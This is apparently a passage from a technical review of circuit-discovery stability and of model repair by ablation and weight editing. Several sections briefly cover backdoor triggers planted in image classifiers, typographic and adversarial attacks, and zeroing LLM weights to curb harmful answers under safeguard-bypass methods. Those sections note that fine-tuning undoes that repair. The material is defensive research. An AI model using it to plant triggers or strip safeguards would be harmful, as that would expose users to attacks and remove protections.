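The top two filters are P and Q, but Q ranks there only because of Photo 1. The bootstrap can detect this dependence without more photographs. The investigator draws five photographs at random from the original five, putting each one back before the next draw, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. They then recompute the averages, record the top two filters, and repeat this many times.

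Photo 1 is missing from a sample with probability (4/5)⁵, or 33%. When it is missing, Q's average is 0 and R takes Q's place in the list. Over many samples, P is in every list, Q is in 67% and R is in 33%. These shares are called inclusion frequencies. The same samples also give an interval for each score. The middle 95% of Q's averages run from 0 to 3, while R's average is always 0.8.

The Jaccard index measures the overlap between two lists as the number of items in both divided by the number in either. The lists {P, Q} and {P, R} have one item in common out of three, so their overlap is 0.33. Two bootstrap samples give the same list 56% of the time, so the average overlap is 0.56 × 1 + 0.44 × 0.33, or about 0.71.

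Two lists of 20 filters share about 18 filters when their overlap is 0.8 and about 14 when it is 0.56. Two lists of 20 drawn at random from ResNet-50's 22,720 filters have an expected overlap of about 0.0004, so an overlap above chance is very weak evidence that a ranking is stable.

### How much circuits change with the data

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, traced instability through each stage of circuit discovery. They first patched every connection in GPT-2 small and measured the exact effect on one input at a time, using the "John and Mary" task and one that involves completing a range of years with a later year. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across inputs was often about half the average effect. With attribution patching, it often exceeded the average.

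Averaging over inputs reduces this variation. With 100 inputs, the standard error of a connection's average score is about 5% in the first case and more than 10% in the second. But a circuit includes only connections that score above a cut-off, and many connections score close to it, so small errors in the averages can change which ones are included.

Méloux and colleagues then built circuits repeatedly in GPT-2 small and in two versions of Llama 3.2 1B, one tuned to follow instructions. They used attribution patching with slopes averaged along a path. They varied the data by taking 100 bootstrap samples, generating new datasets, and paraphrasing the prompts. The table gives the average overlap between pairs of circuits.

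| Task and model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| "John and Mary", GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| "John and Mary", Llama 3.2 1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| "John and Mary", Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Years, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Years, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Verb agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | not tested |
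| Verb agreement, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | not tested |
| Verb agreement, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | not tested |
| Average | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. Only GPT-2's verb-agreement circuit passes, and it consists of a single connection.

Surprisingly, resampling the same data changed the circuits more than generating new data did. One likely reason is that a bootstrap sample repeats some examples and so contains only about 63% of the originals. But the circuits also differed in quality. For Llama 3.2 1B on "John and Mary", they gave a different answer from the full model 66% of the time in the bootstrap runs and 15% of the time with new datasets. So the columns don't isolate the effect of each kind of change.

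Better scoring can remove some of the instability. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) replaces the usual path-averaged score with conductance. The two scores differ when an activation changes unevenly along the path. Suppose the activation stays at 0 for the first half, where the output's slope with respect to it is 4, and rises to 1 in the second half, where the slope is 0. The usual score multiplies the total change by the average slope, giving 1 × 2 = 2. Conductance is 0 because the output was not sensitive to the activation while it was changing. Across samples of 1,000 sentences from the same task, circuits chosen by conductance overlapped at least about as much as those chosen by the usual score, and often more.

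Changes in sentence structure are harder to deal with. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 verb-agreement sentences in GPT-2 small. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and the circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all across groups. The paraphrase overlaps of 0.64 to 0.89 in the table don't contradict this, because Méloux and colleagues averaged scores over whole datasets and did not paraphrase the verb-agreement task.

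The stability of a ranking matters for repair. In one case, when Wu and colleagues took a circuit from one sentence and patched it in another to encourage a plural verb, the model favoured singular verbs instead. It is therefore safer to compare rankings between recognisable groups of inputs, such as dogs on grass and dogs indoors.

### How much circuits depend on the analyst

Méloux and colleagues also kept the data fixed and varied the settings, such as the methods for estimating and averaging the scores. For Llama 3.2 1B Instruct on the years task, they compared the most typical of seven circuits with the other six. The overlap was only 0.09 to 0.57.

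Disagreement between poor circuits is not very informative, though. On "John and Mary", that model's seven circuits gave a different answer from the full model at least 69% of the time. GPT-2 small's circuits for the same task did so only 10% to 14% of the time, and they agreed more with each other. Three of the seven settings gave the same circuit, two gave circuits that overlapped with it by 0.70 and 0.78, and the other two gave circuits that overlapped with it by 0.39 and 0.04.

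Méloux and colleagues built 330 circuits for the years task in GPT-2 small while varying several choices at once. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 connections appeared in any of them. Seven connections appeared in more than 80% of the circuits, and about half of the 464 appeared in fewer than 10%. The circuits consistently left out most of the network and usually included the same few connections, but they differed in which others they included.

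The largest test of agreement is *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026), which studied GPT-2 small on the "John and Mary" task. It combined published options for seven choices: the quantity that guides the search, the ablation, the corrupted inputs, the evaluation metric, the rule for circuit size, the prompt wording and the random seed. After one option crashed, 15,840 combinations remained. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short claim of the kind a company might file under the European Union's AI Act. Each claim stated whether the behaviour depended mainly on early, middle or late layers, and whether the circuit was small, moderate or spread out.

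Only 7,561 combinations produced a claim, because no circuit met the size rule in the others. Among pairs of these combinations, 73.2% produced different claims. The maximum with nine different claims is about 89%. The most common claim, at 41%, placed the behaviour in early layers and a spread-out circuit. The second most common, at 28%, placed it in late layers and a small circuit.

Holding the evaluation metric constant reduced the disagreement the most, but claims still differed in 59.4% of pairs. Holding any one of the other six choices constant left the figure between 70% and 73%. The random seed, which determined the sample of prompts, made almost no difference. In this study, the analyst's choices affected the claims much more than the sample of prompts did, at least for claims this coarse.

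The median pair of circuits had an overlap of 0.04, meaning they shared 4% of their combined connections. Much of this low overlap is due to differences in size. About a third of the circuits had 10 connections and more than a quarter had 10,000. Even when a circuit of 10,000 connections contains all of a circuit of 10, their overlap is only 0.001.

When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, the claims differed in 27% of pairs, against 42% for random sets of connections. This comparison is still uneven, because random sets of 1,000 or more connections touch every head and MLP block in the model and so always produce the same claim. For circuits of 10 to 200 connections, the claims differed in 34% to 58% of pairs for discovered circuits and 64% to 73% for random ones. The discovered circuits carry information about the model, but two analysts could still easily name different layers.

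The uneven loss of results also affects the totals. Almost every combination survived under one evaluation metric and only 22% under another, so the first supplied 52% of the results instead of the intended quarter. The 73.2% figure therefore describes this particular collection of settings, not the probability that two real analysts would disagree.

### Different circuits that do the same job

Low overlap may not matter if the circuits are interchangeable. On Input 1 of the example network, keeping only a and c gives the correct output of −1, and so does keeping only b and c. The two circuits overlap by 0.33, but both are valid. Méloux and colleagues distinguish this non-uniqueness, which would remain even with unlimited data, from instability caused by limited samples or poor estimates. Their experiments measure instability but cannot show how much of it comes from non-uniqueness.

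*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* provides the best evidence for interchangeable circuits. The researchers tested five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on continuing a repeated sequence of words. They removed connections one by one and kept those whose removal changed the output by more than a threshold. They did this three times for each of five word-frequency groups, using new sequences each time.

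Circuits from the same group of words overlapped by 0.80 in the smallest model but only 0.39 in the largest. Yet a circuit built from one sample was about as accurate on another, with a ratio of 0.99 to 1.02. In the four larger models, connections that appeared in the circuits of at least three of the five groups recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. Repeated runs can also improve a circuit. Keeping the connections found in most of them raised accuracy by about five percentage points.

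Mahale replies that the circuits in *Explanation Multiplicity* were not interchangeable. On individual sentences, two circuits were both right or both wrong 60% of the time, barely more often than expected by chance (Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). This reply is weak for the smallest circuits, which were right only about half the time, no better than guessing between the two names. Because they don't do the task, their disagreement can't show that they do it in different ways. The reply is stronger for the largest circuits, which were right 95% of the time but made their few mistakes on different sentences.

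The two results are compatible because *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* mainly varied the inputs, while Mahale mainly varied the settings. Circuits found with the same method and ablation can be good substitutes for each other, but circuits from analysts who chose different settings may not be.

Interchangeable circuits also complicate repair, because one run may list unit a and another may list its substitute b. If two components keep replacing each other on the list across runs, they may be redundant, and the investigator should test them together before dropping either.

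All of these experiments used small models, with at most 2.8 billion parameters, and Mahale used only one model and one task. Overlap was generally lower in Llama 3.2 1B than in GPT-2 small, and lower in the largest Pythia model than in the smallest, so there is little reason to expect rankings to be more stable in larger models. But the larger models also differed in design or in how well they did the task, so these comparisons are weak evidence of a trend.

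### Networks with a known answer

A stable ranking can still be wrong. To check whether a ranking is correct, researchers can build a network whose circuit they know, for example with Tracr, which translates a simple program into the weights of a transformer. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* tested three discovery methods on two such networks. The methods missed part of the known circuit when the researchers had defined it with a different ablation from the one used in the search. When the ablations matched, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly. So which connections count as correct depends on the ablation, even in a network built to have a known circuit.

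Networks made by Tracr differ from trained ones, so a method that works on them might fail on others. *InterpBench* (2024) therefore provides transformers trained to implement a known circuit, with weights and activations similar to those of naturally trained models.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* planted two ways of answering, rather than specific connections, in small transformers. It trained them to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from a memorised table after another. Separate ablations confirmed that six of the models used attention heads for copying and MLP blocks for the table. Circuits for the same cue overlapped by 0.79, and circuits for different cues by 0.21. Adding the connections specific to one cue did not help with the other. The method can therefore detect a real difference in mechanism, but the experiment doesn't test whether it finds the right individual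 connections.

### Stability in image classifiers

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) tested a way to make rankings stable for image classifiers. They took 50 photographs of a class, deleted each with probability 0.6, and listed the highest-scoring channels (feature maps) on those that remained. They repeated this 1,000 times and kept a channel only if they could be confident that it would make the list more than 95% of the time.

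This procedure comes with a guarantee. If p is the chance of deleting a photograph and τ is the required frequency, the decisions about channels that are firmly in or out stay the same after any r changes to the set of photographs, where

r = ln(1.5 − τ) / ln p, rounded down

With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, this is 0.598 / 0.511 = 1.17, so r is 1 and the guarantee covers adding, removing or replacing a single photograph. With 1,000 photographs per class, Anani and colleagues could delete far more of them each time and extend the guarantee to 59 changes.

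In ResNet-101, a larger version of ResNet-50, they zeroed all the channels outside each class's circuit and tested the network on photographs of that class. At their best sizes, the stable circuits recognised 95% of the photographs with 34% of the channels. Circuits from a single ranking recognised 83% with 70% of the channels, and the full network 78%. Keeping every channel that appeared in more than half of the runs gave worse results than the 95% rule. In a vision transformer, the stable circuits were hardly more accurate than ordinary ones.

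The test counts only photographs of the class itself, so a circuit that called everything a crocodile would score 100% on crocodiles. This helps explain how a circuit could recognise 94% of a set of photographs chosen to fool classifiers when the full network recognised 7%. The results show that unstable channels are often unnecessary for recognising a class, but removing them might still harm the recognition of other classes.

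When Anani and colleagues repeated the procedure with 40 random seeds, the circuits for a class overlapped by 0.97 on average. All 40 runs used the same photographs, so this shows that 1,000 rounds of deletion are enough to give consistent results on those photographs, but not whether new photographs would give the same circuit. They came closer to testing that when they rebuilt the circuits from other image collections. The stable circuits usually changed less than the ordinary ones, although both varied widely on a collection of objects from outside the network's 1,000 classes.

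### A procedure for checking a ranking

In the example of the imaginary ResNet-50 that misclassifies some dogs as chickens, the investigator has 20 of the misclassified photographs and a score for each of the 22,720 filters. The investigator wants to know whether the ten filters with the most negative scores are a sound choice for repair.

1. Save every filter's score on every photograph. Resampling then takes only new averages and no new runs of the network. Anani and colleagues needed 2.4 seconds for 1,000 rounds with saved scores, compared with 1.0 second for a single ranking and about 17 minutes without saving.
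2. Draw 1,000 bootstrap samples of the 20 photographs and list the ten most negative filters each time. Record the average overlap between lists and each filter's inclusion frequency. A filter that appears in 95% of the lists is a much safer choice than one that appears in 50%.
3. Score the chosen filters again on new photographs with the same error. The top ten out of 22,720 will include some filters that scored highly by luck, so their original scores tend to exaggerate their effects. New photographs also reveal kinds of error that the first 20 did not include, which no amount of resampling can do.
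4. Repeat the ranking with a second ablation and, where there was a real choice, with a second output or estimation method. *CIRCUS* (2026) calculates inclusion frequencies across such settings and sorts connections into core, contingent and noise. *CircuitKIT* (2026) reports several checks side by side for a similar reason, since changing the ablation can reverse which discovery method looks best. If the ablations disagree, the one that matches the planned repair should decide.
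5. Switch off the ten filters together, then do the same with 99 random groups that have the same number of filters in each layer. If the chosen group were no better than a random one, it would have only a 1% chance of beating all 99. To guard against damage that any disturbance of that size would cause, add the shuffled control that Kousar and Zia used.
6. Report the joint effect with an interval from bootstrap samples of the new photographs. Give the change in the output itself as well as any percentage of the normal effect. Wu and colleagues found that percentages can become enormous when the normal effect is close to zero, even if the circuit's output differs little from the model's.

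For the imaginary network, the report might state that zeroing the ten filters raised the dog logit by 2.1 relative to the chicken logit on 20 new photographs, with a 95% interval of 1.4 to 2.8. The best of the 99 random groups raised it by 0.3. Eight of the ten filters appeared in more than 90% of the bootstrap lists, and six of those eight also ranked in the top 20 under averaging.

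## Repairing a model by switching components off

Zeroing ten filters in the imaginary ResNet-50 made it less likely to classify a dog as a chicken. Leaving those filters off permanently would be a way to repair the model without retraining it, but they would then be off for every other photograph too.

### How COAR-EDIT chooses components

Shah and colleagues call an edit effective if it changes the average margin by at least a chosen amount on the target inputs and by at most another chosen amount on the reference inputs. Their method, COAR-EDIT, uses component scores to pick the components to switch off.

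1. Score every component on each input in the target set and the reference set, using regression on random ablations (COAR).
2. For each component, compute a t-statistic that compares its scores in the two sets.
3. To raise the margins on the target set, switch off the k components with the most negative statistics. To lower them, switch off the k with the most positive. Choose k by trying several values on held-out data.

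The t-statistic is

τ = (m_T − m_R) / √(s_T²/n_T + s_R²/n_R)

where m is the component's average score in a set, s² is the variance of its scores, n is the number of inputs, and T and R stand for target and reference.

The table applies the formula to three filters in the imaginary ResNet-50, with its target set of 20 photographs and reference set of 50.

| Filter | Average score, target | Average score, reference | Standard deviation in each set | τ |
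|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | −0.30 | 0 | 0.20 | −5.7 |
| Q | −0.05 | 0 | 0.02 | −9.4 |
| R | +0.10 | +0.50 | 0.20 | −7.6 |

P is the best filter to switch off, yet it ranks last of the three. Q does a sixth as much harm as P but does it more consistently. Switching off R would lower the margin in both sets, but by less in the target set. An investigator can exclude filters like R by also requiring a clearly negative average on the target set. Choosing k on held-out data shows when switching off the listed filters together does damage, but it can't change their order.

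The statistic is useful only for ranking filters, because at the usual 5% significance threshold, more than 1,000 of ResNet-50's 22,720 filters would pass by chance.

### Five kinds of repair

Shah and colleagues tried COAR-EDIT on five kinds of problem, one of them in two networks. The accuracy figures are for the inputs that each edit was meant to change.

| Aim | Target and reference inputs | Switched off | Accuracy before and after | Cost elsewhere |
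|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct one photograph | 1 and 50 | 3 filters | Wrong, then right | Average margin unchanged |
| Forget "chain-link fence" | 10 and 50 | 8 filters | 66% to 20% | Overall accuracy preserved |
| Help the worst group, birds | 10 and 10 | 210 filters | 64% to 83% | Overall accuracy preserved |
| Help the worst group, faces | 20 and 20 | 26 filters | 47% to 85% | Overall accuracy down 5% |
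| Disarm a planted trigger | 10 and 10 | 25 filters | 37% to 84% | Less than 1 point |
| Resist misleading text | At most 25 of each | 300 weight rows | 54% to 86% | No loss on images without text |

The bird classifier had learned to associate waterbirds with water. The face classifier predicted whether a celebrity had blond hair, and it did badly on blond men because hair colour and gender were correlated in its training data. Its accuracy averaged over the groups rose from 84% to 90% even though its overall accuracy fell, because blond men are a small group and have little effect on overall accuracy.

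As a trigger, the researchers added a small blue square to half of the airplane photographs in CIFAR-10, then trained a ResNet-18 on the altered dataset. Adding the square to test photographs cut accuracy from 89% to 37%. Switching off 25 filters removed most of the square's effect. The correlation between the network's outputs on the same photographs with and without the square rose from 0.41 to 0.92.

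The last repair was to CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. CLIP can classify a photograph by comparing it with the names of the classes, but it also reads any words in the picture, so it may classify a household object with the word "taxi" on it as a taxi. The researchers chose the weight rows using images to which they had added text by computer, and accuracy on held-out images of that kind rose from 51% to 89%. The same edit worked almost as well on photographs of real written labels, which suggests that the rows respond to text in general. The forgetting edit also worked on new kinds of image, including sketches.

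Scoring the components for these repairs took very few examples. Choosing k took more examples, because for the birds and faces the researchers tracked the worst group's accuracy on a validation set, which requires knowing each validation image's group. They chose the edits using only their own scores, so the results don't show whether scores that take less computation would have worked as well.

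"Forgetting" is a generous description of the second repair. An accuracy of 20% is still 200 times what guessing among 1,000 classes would give.

### What it costs to correct one photograph

In the first repair, switching off three filters changed ResNet-50's label for one photograph from "keyboard" to the correct "ballpoint pen". Shah and colleagues then corrected the prediction for each misclassified photograph in ImageNet's validation set, starting from the original network each time. The median repair lowered accuracy on that set by at most 0.2%.

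The validation set has 50,000 photographs, and 0.2% of that is 100. A typical repair therefore corrected one photograph but reduced the number of others classified correctly by up to about 100. More than 100 labels may have changed, because that figure is the number of new mistakes minus the number of new correct answers.

The side effects are also uneven. The photographs whose margins moved most after the ballpoint pen repair, up or down, showed similar objects, many of them pen-like. ImageNet has only 50 validation photographs per class, so if most of the losses fell on a few similar classes, accuracy on those classes would drop sharply while overall accuracy barely changed. More than a quarter of the filters that the repairs switched off came from three layers near the output, which is consistent with the repairs affecting a limited range of images.

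ResNet-50 gets about 12,300 of the validation photographs wrong, and these experiments don't show what would happen if someone applied many of the repairs together. Repairing a whole kind of error has a much better trade-off. Disarming the trigger raised accuracy by 47 percentage points on photographs with the blue square and changed it by less than one point on the others.

### Repairs with Shapley values

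Ghorbani and Zou had earlier repaired two networks by switching off the filters with the most negative Shapley values. The first was a SqueezeNet that labels faces as male or female. It was trained on photographs of celebrities and was much less accurate on Black women than on other groups. The researchers used half of a set of faces balanced across four groups to calculate each filter's Shapley value, which measures its contribution to accuracy.

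On the other half, accuracy for Black women rose from 54.7% to 81.9%, and average accuracy from 84.9% to 91.7%. Accuracy on the celebrity photographs fell only slightly. Switching off filters chosen by conductance raised the average to just 88.7% and took 105 filters, many more than with Shapley values.

The repair made the network's errors less unequal, but these figures don't show that it got better at telling women's faces from men's. Average accuracy rose by 6.8 points, and if the four groups count equally, Black women's 27.2-point gain accounts for all of that rise. The changes for the other three groups must then add up to about zero. White women's accuracy also rose substantially, so men's must have fallen. The same pattern would appear if the network had only become more likely to answer "female".

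The second repair defended Inception-v3 against adversarial attacks, which add faint noise to an image to make a network give it a label the attacker chose. This time the performance measure was the attack's success rate minus the network's accuracy on clean images, so the filters to remove were those with the highest values.

| Filters chosen by | Switched off | Attack success | Accuracy on clean images |
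|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0 | Nearly 100% | 74% |
| Shapley value | 16 | 0.1% | 67% |
| Conductance | 20 | About the same as with Shapley values | 53.2% |

The defence lowered accuracy by seven points, or about 1,750 more errors on the 25,000 test images. It blocked the route that one attack had used, but it failed against an attacker who knew which filters were off and designed new noise for the repaired network. Attacks that the researchers had prepared on other networks became 37% less successful on average.

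### When other predictions need the component

In the example network, where f = 2·min(1, a + b) − 3c, switching off c raises f on Input 1 from −1 to +2, which corrects the mistake. But the network classified Input 2 correctly only because of c, and switching c off there raises f from −3 to 0, a tie between the two classes.

Component c scores −3 on Input 1 and +3 on Input 2 when measured by the correct class's margin, while a and b score 0 on both. Comparing the two inputs therefore ranks c first for removal, although removing it makes the model misclassify the reference input. No choice of units to switch off gets both inputs right. Reducing c's weight from 3 to 1 would, but ablation can only switch a unit off completely. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that simply ablating components is probably not the most effective way to edit a model.

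The same conflict arises in CLIP, where the components that let written words mislead the model also let it read. *Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) repaired five versions of CLIP by switching off attention heads. It ranked the heads by the share of their attention to the image that went to the part containing text. Going down the list, it switched off each head in addition to those already off, and kept it off only if accuracy on images with misleading text improved. It stopped when accuracy on ordinary images had fallen by one percentage point, or after ten heads in a row had failed to help.

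The procedure switched off between 8 and 29 heads, at most about a tenth of any model. On ImageNet photographs with a wrong label written on them, accuracy rose by 17 to 22 points, and accuracy on the ordinary versions fell by less than one point. In a version of CLIP for diagnosing skin lesions, misleading text cut accuracy on one melanoma dataset from 84.1% to 62.1%, and the repair raised it to 81.4%.

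The repair made the models much worse at reading. Their accuracy on a word recognition test fell by 8 to 30 percentage points. The largest model's accuracy fell from about 75% to 54% when it had a short list of words to choose from. Hufe and colleagues therefore recommend the repaired models only where misleading text is a bigger risk than lost reading ability.

The researchers also tested a simpler defence, which used a program to find and blur the text in each image before giving the image to the original CLIP. On the ImageNet photographs with wrong labels written on them, this beat the repair for all five models, by 11 points in one case, and it hardly affected performance on ordinary photographs. Blurring takes extra computation for every image, whereas the repair takes none once it is in place. Even so, anyone proposing an ablation should compare it with a defence that does not change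 the network.

Hufe and colleagues did not test their repair against an attacker who adapts to it. They argue that such a test is not feasible because an attacker can't use gradients to design text. But an attacker could try many words, sizes and positions, so their results don't show whether the repair would resist such an attacker better than the one for Inception-v3.

### Switching components off only when needed

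A permanent ablation affects every image, including those with no text. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) switch off a head only on images where that head is unusually active. They record the usual size of each head's contribution on images without text, then switch a head off on a new image only if its contribution exceeds that size by a chosen number of standard deviations.

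They also choose the heads differently. They split each head's output into features and measure how similar the images that activate each feature are. Images that activate a duck feature look alike, but those that activate a text feature may have nothing in common except words. They select the heads whose features have unusually low similarity for their layer. This step requires no labelled images.

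The table gives average accuracy over five versions of CLIP. The last three columns are for photographs of objects with misleading notes stuck on them.

| Repair | Ordinary images | RTA-100 (1,000 images) | Disentangling (180 images) | PAINT (110 images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% |
| Dyslexify | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 70.9% |
| Low-similarity heads, always off | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% |
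| Low-similarity heads, off when unusually active | 81.4% | 67.7% | 76.8% | 68.4% |

Conditional switching removed most of the drop in accuracy on ordinary images, but reduced the gain on images with misleading text by two to six points. In the largest model, the drop shrank from 2.9 points to 0.4. The lead over Dyslexify is less certain, because Hufe and colleagues used more data to choose their heads and averaged 70.7% on the Disentangling images, not 63.7%.

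*AtPatch* (2026) describes another method that acts while the model runs, by redistributing attention. It argues that fixed edits to neurons suit transformers poorly because attention makes the same neuron behave differently on different inputs. It reports that the method removes planted triggers and unfair predictions with less loss of accuracy than existing methods.

Conditional switching requires a signal that separates the inputs to repair from the rest. Unusual activity is such a signal when the problem is text in an image. It would not help with the example network, because c has an activation of 1 on both inputs.

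### Ablation repairs in language models

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, zeroed individual weights in Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5 to stop the models from writing harmful answers. They scored each weight by multiplying it by the slope of the loss on harmful answers, which is the weight version of gradient times activation. The target set was harmful answers from copies of the models with their safeguards disabled, and the reference set was ordinary instructions and responses.

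Their rule for combining the two sets is stricter than a t-statistic. They list the weights that most support the harmful answers, then remove every weight that also ranks high for the ordinary responses. They choose both cut-offs on held-out data. The rule would exclude filter R in the earlier table, since R matters to the reference set. It would also exclude unit c in the example network, so the network would still get Input 1 wrong.

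Zeroing between 0.0005% and 0.001% of the weights, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 in Llama, sharply reduced harmful answers under several methods of getting round a model's safeguards. Zeroing the next weights on the list, or random weights of similar size, did not. Zeroing weights chosen using one kind of harm, such as malware, also reduced other kinds, such as hate speech. The repaired models could still recognise harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them.

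The largest loss was in following instructions, partly because the models now refused too many requests. For example, they turned down harmless questions about personal finance more often. Refusals don't explain the whole loss, though. When the researchers also disabled refusal, the models often answered harmful requests with incoherent text.

Anyone who can retrain the model can also easily undo most of the repair, because fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored the behaviour. Orgad and colleagues describe their results as insight, not as a defence ready for use.

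They had more lasting success with prevention. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as dangerous medical advice, can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. Zeroing a small set of weights before the fine-tuning reduced this spread, while the model still learned the narrow behaviour. Zeroing a different set, the weights that supported harmful answers, did not help.

Some abilities cannot be removed this cleanly. For example, the same method failed to separate factual knowledge from general ability. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) reports a similar failure for models that reason in writing before they answer. The study could not separate importance for reasoning from importance in general. It also could not locate importance in groups smaller than about 100 neurons, because the effects of single neurons cancelled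 out.

That study also found that removing neurons according to their scores for the final answer destroyed the models' reasoning accuracy but barely changed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A reference set should therefore test the abilities that users need, because a model can lose them with little change in perplexity.

Sometimes the right and wrong answers come from the same components. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025) examines a language model that compared numbers correctly in one question format and wrongly in another. Between 40% and 60% of the sparse autoencoder features were the same in both cases, and changing individual components did not fix the error. Copying the whole attention pattern of layer 10 from the good format into the bad one corrected the answer in all 1,000 trials, and copying it the other way caused the error every time. The repair replaced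 the attention pattern in the layer responsible for the mistake rather than switching any part of the layer off.

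## Repairing a model by changing selected weights

Switching off unit c in the example network corrects Input 1 but spoils Input 2, whereas reducing c's weight can get both inputs right. If w is the size of that weight, the network computes

f = 2·min(1, a + b) − w·c

and w starts at 3. The correct class has a margin of 2 − w on Input 1 and w on Input 2, so any w between 0 and 2 makes both predictions right. Halving w to 1.5 gives Input 1 a margin of +0.5 and leaves Input 2 correct by 1.5.

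A real network has millions of weights and no simple formula for its margins. Most repair methods therefore pick a few weights first, then look for new values that correct predictions on the target set without harming those on the reference set.

### Searching for new values

*Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sohn, Kang and Yoo, 2019) borrows this approach from software engineering, where some tools fix faulty code by generating many candidate patches and testing each one. The 2019 version of its tool, Arachne, changes only weights that feed into the last layer. Its target set is one or more misclassified images, and its reference set is 200 images that the network classifies correctly.

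1. Compute the slope of the loss on the target images with respect to each weight. Keep the weights with the largest slopes, 20 for every target image.
2. Compute each remaining weight's forward impact, which is the weight times the activation it multiplies.
3. Keep every weight that no other weight beats on both measures.
4. Search for new values for the weights that are left.

Suppose weights P, Q and R have slopes of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4 and forward impacts of 1, 3 and 2. Arachne keeps P and Q but drops R, because Q is higher than R on both measures. Sohn and colleagues use two measures because a weight with a large effect on the output may not be the cause of the error.

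The search uses particle swarm optimisation. Each of 100 "particles" is a list of candidate values for the chosen weights. In every round, a particle moves by its velocity, which the program updates as

new velocity = χ × [old velocity + r₁ × (own best − position) + r₂ × (swarm's best − position)]

Here r₁ and r₂ are random numbers, and χ is a constant that stops the particles from diverging. The update pulls each particle towards the best values it has found and the best that any particle has found. The search ends after 100 rounds, or after ten without improvement.

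"Best" means the highest fitness:

fitness = (targets corrected + 1) / (target loss + 1) + (references still right + 1) / (reference loss + 1)

The table applies this formula to the example network, with Input 1 as the target and Input 2 as the reference.

| w | Margin on Input 1 | Margin on Input 2 | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (original) | −1 | 3 | 2.34 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.02 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.05 |
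| 0 (ablation) | 2 | 0 | 2.37 |

Ablation scores barely higher than doing nothing. The search would settle near w = 1, where both predictions are equally safe.

### What Arachne repaired and what it broke

Sohn and colleagues first tried to correct the misclassification of one training image at a time in deliberately under-trained classifiers. In 30 attempts per dataset, Arachne succeeded without causing an error on any of the 200 reference images 20% of the time on pictures of clothing, 63% on German traffic signs and 37% on CIFAR-10. Choosing weights by slope alone succeeded 27% of the time on traffic signs and 20% on CIFAR-10, and choosing them at random never succeeded.

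The failure of random choice is weaker evidence for the ranking than it looks, because both simpler methods changed only one weight for each image to be corrected. Here there was one image, so each method changed a single weight, and the last layer of the CIFAR-10 network has 40,960 weights.

Arachne did better at reducing one type of error. The CIFAR-10 network's most common mistake was labelling cats as dogs. Using five such images as targets, Arachne reduced this mistake by 27.5% in the training data and 21.3% in the test data. Sohn and colleagues compared Arachne with briefly retraining the network on the same 205 images. The table gives average counts over the 10,000 test images.

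| Method | Cats corrected | Dogs broken | All images corrected | All images broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arachne | 90 | 51 | 106 | 98 |
| Retraining | 200 | 92 | 549 | 452 |

Arachne moved the model's boundary between cats and dogs, so the model began classifying some dogs as cats. It affected the other eight classes much less than retraining did. But for every 100 images it corrected, it caused 92 new errors, while retraining caused 82. Its advantage is that users can predict which classes will get worse, which helps if they care more about one class than another.

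Repeated repairs gradually lower a model's accuracy. On a fully trained CIFAR-10 network, Sohn and colleagues tried to correct 20 new images one after another and succeeded with 15. Accuracy on 5,000 other images fell from 72.3% to 70.0%, or about 0.15 percentage points per successful repair. This loss is close to that from correcting one ImageNet photograph by switching off filters, which lowered accuracy by at most 0.2% in the median case. Making finer changes to the weights did not reduce the loss per correction here, although the networks differ too much for a firm comparison. Sohn and colleagues present Arachne as a temporary patch until proper retraining is possible.

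### Using the training history

Arachne ranks weights by their effect on the wrong predictions alone, so it may choose weights that many right predictions need. Tokui, Tokumoto and colleagues (2022), in *NEURECOVER*, address this by comparing the network with a copy saved one training pass earlier. Some images were right in the earlier copy and are now wrong ("regressed"), and others were wrong and are now right ("improved"). Their tool, NeuRecover, selects the weights that meet three conditions:

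- They rank high on both slope and forward impact for the regressed images.
- They changed a lot during the last training pass.
- They do not rank high on both measures for the improved images.

NeuRecover considers all fully connected layers, not just the last. Its fitness formula uses the share of images corrected or preserved, whereas Arachne's uses the number, which makes the balance between repair and damage depend on how many images are in each set.

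Tokui and colleagues tested these choices on nine combinations of network and dataset. The table gives averages over the nine.

| Version of NeuRecover | Wrong predictions corrected | Right predictions broken |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 11.1% | 3.8% |
| Ignoring how much weights changed | 13.5% | 4.0% |
| Not protecting the improved images | 13.8% | 5.4% |
| With Arachne's fitness formula | 23.6% | 15.6% |

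Protecting the improved images reduces damage, but the new fitness formula reduces it much more. The formula also matters more than the method's main idea, which is to use the training history to choose weights.

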